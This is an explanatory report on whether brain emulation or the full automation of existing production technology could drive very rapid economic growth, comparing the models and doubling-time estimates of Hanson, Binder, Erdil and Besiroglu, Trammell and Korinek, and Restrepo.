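# Is brain emulation needed for very rapid economic growth, or would automating existing technology be enough?

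## What are the two routes, and how fast is "very rapid" growth?

Brain emulation and full automation are two proposed ways the world economy could grow many times faster than it does now. Brain emulation would copy human minds into software. A laboratory would scan a brain in fine detail, engineers would build a computer model from the scan, and the model would do the work the original person could have done. It could run in as many copies as there were computers to run them. Under full automation, AI systems and robots that aren't copies of particular people would do every task that production needs, including building more machines. The economist Robin Hanson, who calls an emulated worker an "em", is the best-known proponent of the idea that emulation would transform growth. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, recently made a detailed calculation for the automation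 route.

Both proposals start from the fact that factories today can make more lathes to order, but not more adult workers. Software minds of either kind would remove that limit.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Economists usually quote growth as a percentage per year, but high rates are easier to understand as a doubling time, the number of years output takes to double. If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693.

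| Pace | Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after ten years at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output today | 3.1% | about 23 years | 1.4 times |
| Threshold of "explosive" growth | 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times |
| Yearly doubling | 100% | 1 year | about 1,000 times |
| Monthly doubling | about 410,000% (4,096-fold) | 1 month | about 10³⁶ times |

The top row uses the International Monetary Fund's forecast for 2026, from Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). The last cell of the bottom row shows the result of doubling every month for ten years. No economy could do that, so a forecast of monthly doubling can only describe a short burst.

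The 30% threshold comes from *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which counts growth as explosive when world output in some year is more than 30% above its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing output with its earlier peak excludes rebounds from disasters. In *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the same review, the research group Epoch AI explains that 30% was chosen because it is about ten times the growth rate of today's most advanced economies.

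Binder calculates that a fully automated economy would double roughly every year. Hanson forecasts a doubling every week to every month, as quoted in Econlib (2008). An economy that doubles every year grows well above the 30% threshold, but it would need twelve years to grow as much as Hanson's slowest case, monthly doubling, grows in one. Whether a given route is "enough" therefore depends on which row of the table one means by "very rapid" growth.

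Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, gives continuously compounded growth rates, so the doubling time is 0.693 divided by the rate. His figure for an economy with free labour and equipment running its current hours is 0.61 a year. At that rate, the economy doubles in 1.1 years and grows 84% a year, not 61%.

### Emulations, AI systems and AGI

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, built from a detailed scan, that behaves as that brain would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) also requires an *emulation* to produce its outputs through the same internal chain of causes as the original, at some chosen level of biological detail. A model that only has to match the outputs is a *simulation*. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which may imitate the writer's style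 and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, however, it will probably make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to specify the brain that wrote it. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

Building a brain emulation takes two kinds of knowledge, according to the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. One is the wiring, meaning which neurons connect to which and how strongly. The other is the set of rules by which neurons respond to their inputs and change over time. Engineers couldn't run an emulation from the wiring alone, and the rules alone would give them only a generic brain, not a particular person's. Neuroscientists have had the complete wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans* for almost four decades and still have no faithful emulation of it.

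An AI system, by contrast, is software that people build or train to do tasks without copying any individual brain. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) defines it in nearly the same words. Cost matters because a machine that does a job for ten times the wage will not replace many people. Binder does not think AGI exists yet, and he reports that his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

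Full automation requires more than AGI, because physical work must be automated too. Binder thinks this extra step is short. He argues that any system that can do every remote job can also control a machine, and that skilled physical work doesn't require a human body on site, as people have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s. This argument is reasonable but unproven, and AGI without robots would leave construction sites much as they are. Full automation need not cover every job, however. The growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* depend mostly on automating manufacturing, construction, mining and utilities, so people could still work as babysitters or barristers without slowing industrial production.

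Both routes need steel, electricity and computer chips, and both need robots for physical work, since even an emulated bricklayer would need a body. They differ in how people obtain the mind that directs the work, either by copying a brain or by training software from scratch.

### Three meanings of "automating existing technology"

People can mean different things when they say that existing technology would be enough, and much of the disagreement over growth comes from confusing these meanings.

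The most literal meaning is that companies deploy today's AI tools as they are. Forecasts that assume this predict small gains. Binder mentions an analysis by a Nobel laureate (evidently Daron Acemoglu) that put AI's contribution to US GDP at about 1% over a decade, and he objects that it in effect assumed AI would stay at its 2023 level for ten years. The objection is fair, since the tools of 2026 can do much more. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), which collects growth scenarios from many authors, includes a more generous one from Goldman Sachs, in which widespread adoption eventually raises world GDP by 7% over ten years, or about 0.7% a year. Even if the bank's estimate were five times too low, the boost would be only about three percentage points a year, and the world economy would take over a decade to double. Deploying current tools more widely is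 worth a lot of money, but it does not reach any of the lower three rows of the table.

In a stronger sense, much more capable machines replace the workers while production methods stay as they are. Robots and data centres do the work, but a car still needs as much steel as before, a tonne of aluminium as much electricity, and a factory as much concrete. Binder calls this "full automation, but no other technological improvement", and he takes his production methods from US government tables for 2017. This is the main comparison with brain emulation, because it isolates the effect of replacing the workers from everything else the machines might do.

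"Existing technology" is a slightly misleading name for the automation route, because the factories exist but the AGI to run them does not, and neither do enough robots. In the discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder says he assumes that the research needed to create AI and robot workers is already finished, and that running an AI worker takes about as much computing power as a human brain. He grants that if it took a thousand times as much, the cost could slow growth considerably, though he expects this would not last long. The automation route therefore includes an invention at least as large as any since the computer, and the claim is only that no others are needed after it.

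Existing technology is also different from existing equipment. Binder considers how fast the economy could grow starting with today's equipment and, separately, how fast it could grow with today's technology once it had a stock of machines suited to rapid growth. His estimate of a yearly doubling applies to the second case, and he expects the changeover to take several years.

The broadest meaning is automation followed by new inventions, with AI systems doing the research as well as the work. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production, which lets machines make more machines, would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically under a wide range of assumptions. Automating research lets machines make *better* machines, which would speed up this change but might not cause it without automated production. The highest forecasts tend to depend on automated research. Leopold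 Aschenbrenner, in the collection of scenarios just mentioned, forecasts growth of 30% a year and possibly several doublings a year, based on an "intelligence explosion" in which AI improves AI. Epoch AI also considers its strongest argument to be the one in which AI contributes to science and so to its own improvement.

The line between fixed methods and new ones is sometimes blurry. When a mining company buys lunch for its staff, the government's tables count the lunches as an input to ore, along with driver cabs and payroll systems. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* removes these costs because a mine without workers does not need them. This technically changes the production method, but it requires hardly any invention. Keeping methods rigidly fixed therefore makes the estimate somewhat too low. Binder does not expect them to stay fixed anyway. He writes that within a few doublings,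 AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones and would transform production further. The fixed case is useful because it is deliberately conservative. If automation is enough even with fixed methods, very rapid growth does not require new inventions.

### Necessary, sufficient, first

This report separates three questions: whether emulation is necessary for very rapid growth, whether automation is sufficient for it, and which would come first. Inferring the answer to one from another can lead to mistakes.

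In a hypothetical history, neuroscientists produce a working emulation of a human brain in 2045. Companies run millions of copies to direct robots, and output begins to double every year. In 2050 engineers finish an AGI that could have run the same factories for less money. Emulation produced the growth first, but it was not necessary, because automation would have been sufficient to produce the same growth five years later.

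Now suppose that the AGI of 2050 cannot do one job that every factory depends on, that only human minds can do it, and that there are too few people to fill the posts. The dates are all the same, but automation is no longer enough, and rapid growth requires the emulations.

The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts emulation decades away if AGI does not arrive, and at least about a year after AGI if it does. AI systems would then come first, but that alone would not show that they are enough for very rapid growth.

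If automation without emulation is sufficient for some pace of growth, then emulation is not necessary for that pace. But if automation falls short, that does not show emulation is necessary, because the cause might be a shortage of energy or ore that would limit copied brains too. To show that emulation is necessary, one would have to identify something the automated economy lacks that a copied human mind in particular would supply.

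### Physical output and GDP

"Output" can mean physical output or real GDP, which grow at similar rates in ordinary times but could diverge in a growth explosion. Physical output is the quantity of things made, such as tonnes of steel, kilowatt-hours, robots and houses. Real GDP adds up the quantities of all goods and services, but weights each by its price. When a good becomes very cheap, producing more of it adds very little to real GDP.

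In a simple example, people spend half their money on machine-made goods and half on services that only humans provide. Over one year, the quantity of goods doubles and their price halves, while the quantity and price of services stay the same. Total spending in dollars doesn't change, but output rises by 50% measured at last year's prices and by 33% measured at this year's. US statisticians use the geometric average of the two, which gives growth of about 41%. If goods had started at only a fifth of spending, the same doubling would have raised measured GDP by about 15%, half the threshold for explosive growth.

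Binder declines to convert his results into GDP because machines that make everything, including themselves, would wreck the prices that any conversion relies on. He adds that military power and material abundance depend on how much gets built, not on what it sells for. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also separates industrial expansion from GDP, and notes that statisticians have no clean way to value wholly new kinds of product.

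A gap like this may already be visible. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 459*, describes a paper by economists at the University of Virginia, the AI company Anthropic and the Bank of Canada. They estimate that the AI economy in the United States is growing at about 2,000% a year, doubling in under three months, while little of that growth shows up in GDP statistics. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the estimate is preliminary and a sector that starts small would barely change the national total however it was measured.

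Some of the estimates in this debate are of physical output, and others are of GDP. Binder's are physical, though his tables express quantities in dollars at 2017 prices. The 30% threshold in *Explosive growth from AI automation* refers to world output as statistical agencies measure it, so Epoch AI's odds of reaching it (slightly better than even this century) concern GDP. The IMF, Acemoglu and Goldman Sachs figures do too. Hanson forecasts the size of the world economy, and Trammell and Korinek work with total output in economic growth models. Both measures are closer to GDP than to physical output.

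A yearly doubling in Binder's sense is therefore different from 100% growth in the statistical sense. In the example above, when physical output doubles every year, measured growth exceeds 30% only if machine-made goods account for a little under two-fifths of spending or more. They may well do so, at least while the boom lasts, because an economy growing at Binder's maximum rate puts nearly everything it makes into new machines and factories, which GDP counts as investment. But if people had most of the goods they wanted and spent their incomes on one another's time, the economy could keep doubling its factories every year while its official growth rate stayed below 10%.

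## Why would growth speed up if workers could be manufactured?

A workshop with ten tailors and ten sewing machines gains a little from an eleventh machine, which can be used when another jams. It gains almost nothing from a thirtieth, because nobody is free to use it. Likewise, in a whole economy with a fixed number of workers, each new machine adds less than the one before. Economists call machinery an *accumulable* input, meaning people can increase it by investing output. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu point out that labour is unusual because it matters so much to production yet isn't accumulable. They therefore expect a substitute for workers to raise growth far more than, say, fusion power would.

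### Extra machines with a fixed workforce

A standard formula for output is *Y* = *T* × *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3), where *Y* is yearly output, *T* is technology, *K* is capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) and *L* is the number of workers. Doubling capital without adding workers raises output by only 26%.

Suppose that capital is worth three years of output, that 5% of it wears out each year, and that people invest 20% of what they produce. Replacing worn-out equipment takes 15% of output, which leaves 5% for expansion. But output grows only a third as fast as the capital stock, so replacement takes a growing share of output. Once capital is worth four years of output, replacement uses the whole 20% and growth stops, with output just 15% above its starting level. Even if people invested everything they produced, growth would stop at about 2.6 times the starting level, because replacement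 would then use all output.

Real economies have kept growing because better technology has made each worker more productive. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put this improvement at about 2% a year in developed countries since the Industrial Revolution.

### When people can build workers too

If people can build workers as well as machines, doubling both doubles output. Counting the manufactured workers as part of the capital stock gives a very simple model:

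*Y* = *AK*

*A* is the output that a unit of capital produces in a year. Trammell and Korinek describe it as the number of machines a machine can build per year, and 1/*A* is the payback time. Each year people add *sY* to the capital stock, where *s* is the share of output they invest, and lose *δK* to wear, where *δ* is the share that wears out. The stock therefore changes by *sY* − *δK*. Replacing *Y* with *AK* and dividing by *K* gives its growth rate:

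*g* = *sA* − *δ*

Output is always *A* times capital, so it grows at the same rate. With capital worth three years of output, *A* is one-third.

| Share of output invested | Fixed workforce | Manufactured workers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Output rises 15%, then stops | 1.7% a year, doubling every 42 years |
| 100% | Output rises 2.6-fold, then stops | 28% a year, doubling every 2.4 years |

These rates are continuously compounded, so 28% amounts to 33% over a full year, just above the threshold for explosive growth. The three-year figure is a round number. Erdil and Besiroglu put US capital in 2019 at about $70 trillion and output at $20 trillion, so capital equals 3.5 years of output. Binder's faster estimate comes from data on individual industries.

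Manufacturing workers removes the ceiling on growth but doesn't by itself make growth fast. If people invest about 20% of output, roughly today's rate, the automated economy in the table grows by 1.7% a year, more slowly than the world economy does now. Growing by 30% a year with a three-year payback would require investing 94% of output. With investment still at 20%, the payback time would have to fall below eight months.

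### Would investing a fifth of output be enough?

Erdil and Besiroglu get explosive growth from investing only 20% of output, because their AI workers are very cheap. In their model, workers and equipment are separate, and investors choose the mix. If depreciation is small, growth passes 30% a year when an AI worker costs less than *s*^(10/7) × $150,000, where *s* is the share of output invested. At 20%, that threshold is $15,000. They estimate that an AI worker would cost about that much, using the chip prices of the time and a best guess that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second.

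At that price the combined stock of equipment and AI workers would pay for itself in about eight months. But this result depends on investors putting 70% of their money into AI workers, which would leave each one with about $6,400 of equipment. The average American worker had about $390,000 in 2019. The formula may work well for small changes in the mix of equipment and workers, but a steelworks could not run on one-sixtieth of the equipment per worker, however many workers it had.

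The $15,000 also leaves out robot bodies. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that an industrial spot-welding robot costs around $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, people would have to invest 83% of output rather than 20%. This is a pessimistic case, because many wouldn't need one and chips keep getting cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge the omission and say they do not strongly endorse the calculation.

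Rapid growth in these models therefore depends on either very cheap workers or much more investment. People would have good reason to invest more, since a machine with a three-year payback earns about 28% a year after accounting for wear. Automation would also shift income towards capital, and Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live off capital save more of their income than wage earners do. Saving could fall instead if retirees owned most of the machines and spent the proceeds.

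The money to start the process might still have to come partly from wages. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, describe artificial labour as something that does the work of labour in production but can be accumulated like capital. They ask when savings from machine income alone can pay for further automation, a point they call breakaway. Before that point, automating too quickly can reduce wages, and therefore workers' savings, enough to undermine the funding for further automation.

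Very high reinvestment doesn't require everyone to become thrifty, though. *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes a toy model in which a group of investors builds a fully automated sector that reinvests all its output and eventually dominates the economy. Using the figures in the table, a sector that started with 1% of all capital and grew at 28% a year, while the rest grew at 1.7%, would hold half of all capital after about 17 years.

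Construction delays would slow growth without stopping it. In the version of the *AK* model that Erdil and Besiroglu use to study delays, an average wait of three years between paying for a machine and using it would cut growth by about 40%. This assumes that the economy invests all its output and that a machine pays for itself after three years of use.

### Hanson's 2001 model

Robin Hanson modeled the change from human to machine workers in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). His term "machine intelligence" covers AI and brain emulations, which he then called uploads. The model includes ordinary computers, which help people do their jobs, and intelligent machines, which can take over those jobs. Both get cheaper at the same rate.

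While computers are expensive, nobody buys intelligent machines. Ordinary computers make people more productive, and wages rise with output per person. Eventually machine workers cost no more than the people they could replace, and employers begin to buy them. The workforce can then grow as fast as people choose to build machines, and wages fall along with the price of computers. Human incomes can still rise if people own enough of the capital.

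Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years, a decline of about 35% a year at a continuous rate. General technology improves by 1% a year and the human population grows by 1.5%. Labour has a weight of 0.25 in production, ordinary computers 0.02 and other capital 0.5. Before machine intelligence, growth is

(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 35%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3% a year.

Afterwards, labour's weight passes to computers, and growth is

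(1% + 0.27 × 35%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45% a year.

The doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. If only humans can still do some jobs, and those jobs keep a weight of 0.05, it falls to 27 months instead.

Most of this acceleration comes from the falling price of computers. If prices stood still, the same formula would give growth of 4.3% a year with machine workers, compared with 2.9% without them. Growth would be 37% a year if prices halved every two and a half years, the rate *Explosive growth from AI automation* gives for recent hardware. Hanson's result therefore supports the idea that automation plus rapidly improving computers would transform growth, but not that automation with unchanged technology would be enough.

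Machine workers alone speed up growth so little in this model because Hanson assumes diminishing returns to all inputs together. The weights on the inputs add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70%. He chose this to be conservative, and when he raises the weights by a fifth, the doubling time drops below six months. On the other hand, he makes growth too fast by assuming that machines never wear out and take no time to build.

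Investment also rises sharply in Hanson's model, although he doesn't dwell on it. He assumes that investors demand a constant interest rate while growth is steady, and gives logarithmic preferences as one possible reason. With those preferences and a 5% discount rate, the economy invests about a quarter of its output before machine intelligence and about 70% afterwards. As in the *AK* model, people must reinvest most of what the machines produce.

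Hanson checks whether his results depend on computers suddenly becoming able to do every job. In a second version of his model, people's advantage over computers varies by job, and computers first take over the jobs where it is smallest. Growth still speeds up, and the takeover can be quick. If jobs are ranked by the human advantage, and that advantage is three times as large three-quarters of the way up the ranking as it is a quarter of the way up, computers could go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years, assuming output per person grows by 22% a year.

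Hanson is wary of a variant of his model in which technology improves with production experience. In this variant, moving less than one percentage point of weight from people to computers cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and a slightly larger shift leaves no steady growth rate. Such a small change in the inputs should not decide between ordinary growth and an explosion, so Hanson sensibly relies on his simpler version.

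### Manufactured researchers

Researchers are workers too, so if workers can be manufactured, technology starts to depend on investment. Doubling the machines and workers in a factory economy doubles its output at best. But every factory can use the same idea at once, so doubling the researchers as well makes all the factories more productive. Economists have estimated that a lasting doubling of research effort in the United States raises the level of technology by about 25%. Doubling machines, workers and researchers together would then multiply output by about 2.5.

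When returns to scale exceed one, each expansion funds more researchers and machines than the last, and the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. Suppose the first doubling took a year and each later one took 10% less time than the one before. The economy would double infinitely many times within ten years. This is physically impossible, so the equations must stop applying at some point, but growth could become very fast before then.

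Trammell and Korinek give the condition for this kind of growth as

*ξ* / (1 − *α*) > *β*

where *α* measures how strongly output responds to capital, *ξ* measures how strongly research responds to it, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu write it as

*r* + *d* > 1

where *r* is the return to research and *d* is the return to scaling up all the physical inputs. These are the same condition in different letters, with *r* equal to *ξ*/*β* and *d* equal to *α*. The estimate for the US economy puts *r* at about 0.32, so growth accelerates if *d* is above 0.68. Even Hanson's cautious 0.77 would pass this test if researchers were among the workers people could build.

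Automating only research is much less promising. If factories still need human workers, explosive growth requires *r* itself to be greater than 1, and for the economy as a whole it is about a third. Trammell and Korinek calculate that automated research would then raise long-run growth from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. They note that *r* is much higher in some fields, perhaps 5 in semiconductors and above 1 in software, so chips and software might improve explosively even if other industries did not.

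A formula that makes technology respond to research effort in this way can't hold for very large, sudden increases in effort. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell points out that more engineers can help speed up an assembly line, but no number of them can make unlimited progress in five minutes. He also describes a rival theory in which companies invest in a new product only if they expect to profit before someone improves on it. A large supply of cheap researchers might shorten the time they have to profit and so discourage investment. If one has to choose, Trammell thinks the standard account is closer to the truth, but he considers it too simple to trust far outside past experience.

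Growth can feed back into productivity through data as well as research. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), producing more generates data that helps to automate more tasks. In its analysis, growth is explosive if both capital and data accumulate, but finite if only one does.

Land and other natural resources limit the speedup, because people can't manufacture more of them. Trammell and Korinek find that if these resources account for 5% of income, full automation with steadily improving technology still raises long-run growth more than tenfold. With technology improving by 1% a year, for example, the long-run rate would rise from 1.5% to 20%. But an economy that started with capital worth three years of output and invested 20% of its output would need more than a century to reach even 10% growth. One that invested everything would start at about 28% and slow towards 20% as land became scarce.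 The long-run rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how fast the economy would grow in the first decades after automation.

### Output when computers can do all essential work

*We Won't be Missed* takes a different starting point, an economy with AGI and ever more computing power, or compute. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, divides work into bottlenecks, which must expand if growth is to continue, and supplementary work, which need not. He suggests that producing energy is an example of bottleneck work and that hospitality may be supplementary. As compute grows, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, and output approaches

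*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the amount of compute and *H* is the human workforce, measured by the compute needed to do the same work. A further term, omitted here, covers supplementary jobs that machines never take over. Its size is limited by what it would cost to automate them.

The plus sign is the most important part of Restrepo's equation because it means that, in his end state, people and machines add to output separately. Today they multiply each other's output, so a shortage of either holds back both. In the end state, an engineer whose work would take 10¹⁶ operations a second saves the economy that much compute, and is paid what that compute is worth. Output can keep growing with a fixed number of engineers, whose share of income shrinks towards zero. The equation describes the end of the process. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that,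 before then, the tasks still left to people can keep the acceleration slow.

Once computers can do the work of people, output grows as fast as compute. If computers also do the research, output grows faster than compute by a fraction equal to the return to research. With a return of about a third, 30% annual growth in compute would produce 40% annual economic growth.

Restrepo concludes that AGI need not cause a growth explosion, which seems to contradict the increasing-returns argument. He reaches this conclusion because he assumes that compute, *Q*, grows at a given rate regardless of what happens to the economy. If people instead bought more data centres as output rose, *Q* would behave like capital in the *AK* model. Adding automated research would then give increasing returns, and growth would accelerate.

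### Emulated workers and AI systems in the models

None of these models includes a variable for where a worker's mind came from. The *AK* model counts all manufactured workers as capital. When Hanson announced the first version of his analysis, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), he explained machine intelligence as "uploads or AIs". Erdil and Besiroglu's model uses only the price of a worker, and Restrepo's uses the compute required for each task. Replacing every AI system in these equations with an emulation of equal cost and ability would not change the growth rates.

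Emulated workers and AI systems could still affect growth differently if their costs differed, though the effect of cost depends on the model. The table shows what would happen if an emulated worker cost ten times as much as an AI system.

| Model | Where cost enters | Effect of a tenfold higher cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu, without new ideas | Price of each worker | Growth is about one-fifth as fast |
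| Hanson | Price of the computers that replace people | Replacement starts about six years later, with the same growth afterwards |
| Restrepo | Compute needed for each task | Each unit of compute produces a tenth as much, but output grows at the same rate |

The faster workers can be copied, the faster the workforce can expand. Emulations and AI systems have the same advantage here over people, who take about two decades to raise and train. With either, the best researchers could also be copied many times. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the return to research would be about 0.6 instead of one third if average ability didn't fall as the number of researchers grew.

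AI systems may have an advantage over brain emulations in large research projects. Trammell and Korinek suggest that research could suffer less from crowding if a bigger budget bought larger, well-integrated minds as well as more of them. An AI system can be built as a larger mind, but a faithful emulation stays the size of the brain it copies, so a thousand emulated scientists would still have to explain their ideas to one another.

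Emulation would be necessary only if a copied brain could do some bottleneck task that no other AI system could. In Restrepo's model, a task that no computer can do requires infinite compute, so the bottleneck task would have to require infinite compute for every AI system but a finite amount for a copied brain.

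## Why did Robin Hanson expect brain emulation to start the next growth era?

In the 1990s Robin Hanson doubted that any single invention could make the world economy grow explosively. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, worked out what such an invention would have to do and concluded that no technology so far had done it. A decade later he argued that a machine substitute for human workers could cause such growth, and that emulated brains were the most likely substitute.

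### The return on the worst investment

Investors fund the most profitable projects first and work down until the next project would pay too little to be worth saving for. Hanson argues that a technology that improves only the best projects adds little to growth, because companies race to be first. If a new operating system is expected to be enormously profitable, rivals start earlier and spend more until the expected return falls to the ordinary rate. To speed up growth a lot, a technology has to raise the return on the least profitable project that investors still fund. That project could be anything from a car park to a dairy, so the technology must improve almost everything.

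Bottlenecks make it harder for one cheaper technology to speed up growth across the economy. Even if generating electricity cost almost nothing, the economic effect would be small at first, because most of an electricity bill is for delivery. Computers were getting cheaper very quickly, but it still took years to train people who understood both computers and the businesses that used them.

Hanson's equations allow a rough calculation of how large the improvement would have to be. He estimated that in 1995 the worst project that received funding returned 10% a year, counting the benefits to everyone, and he assumed somewhat arbitrarily that the investor received half. With his values for impatience and population growth, explosive growth would require a return of about 56% a year. For the economy to double every month, the return would have to be nearly 1,700% a year, so even the worst of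 these projects would have to pay for itself in about three weeks. Hanson found it hard to see how one technology could do this. He thought all new technologies together might produce fast growth by around 2150.

### Why a substitute for labour could be enough

Every project needs workers. Hanson points out in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) that about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, and much of the rest pays for labour indirectly. By contrast, mining, energy, transport and construction are each a small part of the economy. He thinks even radical nanotechnology would only cut the cost of capital in manufacturing, which made up less than a tenth of US GDP.

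If companies can build workers, they can staff even the last project without hiring people away from another. A substitute for labour is therefore broad enough to pass Hanson's 1998 test, but its returns might not be high enough. For example, a three-year payback gives a return of 28% after wear, at which his 1998 equations would give growth of only about 12% a year.

Hanson's argument for very rapid growth doesn't require the workers to be emulations. He writes in IEEE Spectrum that machines able to do most important mental tasks as well as people seem sufficient. He favoured emulation because engineers could copy a brain without understanding how the mind works, which he thought made it the best chance of getting such machines within a century.

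Emulation could make the changeover more sudden, however. Hanson pictures jobs as a landscape being flooded by machines, with the jobs people do best on the highest ground. AI systems with uneven abilities would flood it gradually. But an emulation would have roughly the same strengths and weaknesses as a person, so many jobs would sit at about the same height. Once emulations became slightly cheaper than people, employers could replace workers in a huge number of jobs almost at once. This is a good reason to expect a quicker changeover in office work. The argument is weaker for bricklaying, where emulations would also need robot bodies, and it doesn't address how fast the economy would grow afterwards.

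### Past growth eras

Hanson bases his estimate of the pace partly on history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000) fits three growth modes (hunting, farming and industry) to two million years of estimated world output. The figures in the table are from his 2008 essay. For the hunting era he uses population, which grew from about 10,000 to 4 million.

| Era | Doubling time | Growth compared with the previous era | Number of doublings |
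|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times as fast | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times as fast | 10, as of 2008 |

Each change of era took less time than one doubling in the era before it. Hanson infers that if the next era grew 60 to 250 times as fast as the industrial one, the economy would double every week to month. His own figures give a longer range. Dividing his 15-year doubling time by 250 gives about three weeks, and by 60 gives three months. With today's doubling time of about 23 years, the range becomes roughly five weeks to four and a half months.

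The change could also begin abruptly. If it were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, relative to the growth rates involved, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth. Two years later, output might have grown a million-fold. Hanson also suggests that a new era may be overdue, because the industrial economy has already doubled more times than the farming or hunting economies did. If the comparison is instead with the growth of animal brains before humans appeared, the new era would start in about 2075.

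Two jumps are very little evidence for a third, and Hanson wrote in 2000 only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. His fuller conclusion, quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, depends on economic history really being a series of such modes and on the next transition resembling the earlier ones.

Both conditions are open to doubt. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, one participant thinks the past ten thousand years are too complicated to model with a single variable and a few fixed parameters. Another replies that forecasters often do better when they ignore the details of a case and look at the overall pattern, at least when predicting the immediate future. That gives little support to a forecast of a new economic era.

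Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* explains the same history differently, through a loop in which new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Growth sped up until about 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they got richer, and it has been roughly constant since about 1900. AI systems that could replace human labour might restart the loop. If this explanation is right, history gives us reason to expect faster growth once people can turn output into workers, but no reason to expect a jump of 60 or 250 times.

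### An economy of copied workers

*The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) describes in detail an economy of brain emulations, or "ems". Hanson assumes that ems arrive while other AI is less than halfway to human ability, so there is still plenty of work for ems to do. In his scenario, a company trains one em for a job and then makes as many copies as it needs. Most ems are temporary copies that finish a short task and are then deleted.

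Copying drives wages down, because as long as an em earns more than it costs to run, someone can profit by making another. Hanson estimates that by the time scans of 1,000 people are competing for jobs, and engineers have found 1,000 useful adjustments to the scanned minds, almost all wages will be within a factor of four of the cost of hardware, energy and cooling. Biological humans can't compete at those wages, but they live comfortably if they own investments in the em economy.

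The typical em runs about 1,000 times as fast as a human brain. One reason, Hanson says in Future Thinkers' *Robin Hanson*, is that a slower em might spend years learning a trade and then find its skills useless because the economy had changed. If the economy doubled every month, an em at this speed would experience about 83 years per doubling, enough for a whole career.

If ems ran much faster, signal delays would make conversation awkward. Hanson calculates that ems running at 1,000 times human speed must be within 15 kilometres of one another to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Light takes a ten-thousandth of a second to travel that distance and back, which would feel to them like a tenth of a second. In his scenario, ems therefore crowd into a few dense, hot cities, where cooling pipes fill about half the space. The era lasts a year or two by the calendar, which a typical em would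 experience as one or two thousand years.

Hanson lists the idea that such fast minds explain the fast growth as one of the "growth myths". The cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed, so one em at 1,000 times human speed costs about as much as 1,000 ems at human speed and does about the same amount of work.

Bill Woolsey, a reader commenting on Econlib, asked what an economy of brain emulations ("ems") would produce every month, and why. Hanson answered that it would mostly produce what ems need to exist, such as computers, energy, cooling and buildings. So his forecast is easiest to understand as one about physical output, though he states it as growth of the whole economy.

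### Where the one-month estimate comes from

Hanson chose a doubling time of one month after considering growth models, the speed of modern factories and past growth eras. A review on Econlib quotes his calculation for factories. Some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took as long to make, a printer could copy itself in about a week, or in five weeks if the other half took ten times as long. Hanson concludes that today's manufacturing technology could reproduce itself in a few weeks to a few months.

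This calculation is too optimistic. Such a printer can't make parts such as motors and computer chips, which need much more elaborate factories. Other machines must also produce the plastic, the electricity and the building that houses the printer. Binder's estimate, which accounts for suppliers, is 1.1 years, about thirteen times as long as Hanson's month.

The table shows how far each of the grounds supports a monthly doubling, and whether it depends on emulation.

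| Ground | What it supports | Does it depend on emulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Growth models in which factories make workers | Faster growth, at a pace that depends on costs and investment | No, any machine that can do the work would serve |
| Factories that reproduce their own mass | Weeks to months, if the printer is typical | No, this is a claim about existing factories |
| Past growth eras | Three weeks to three months, on Hanson's figures | No, the pattern doesn't identify the next technology |

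In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson also argues that growth would be fast because companies would compete more fiercely, cities would be denser, and a firm could copy a successful team as a unit. A firm could copy a team of AI systems just as easily. Caplan agrees with some of Hanson's points but expects them to add only a few percentage points to annual growth. Hanson gives no numbers for them in the passage.

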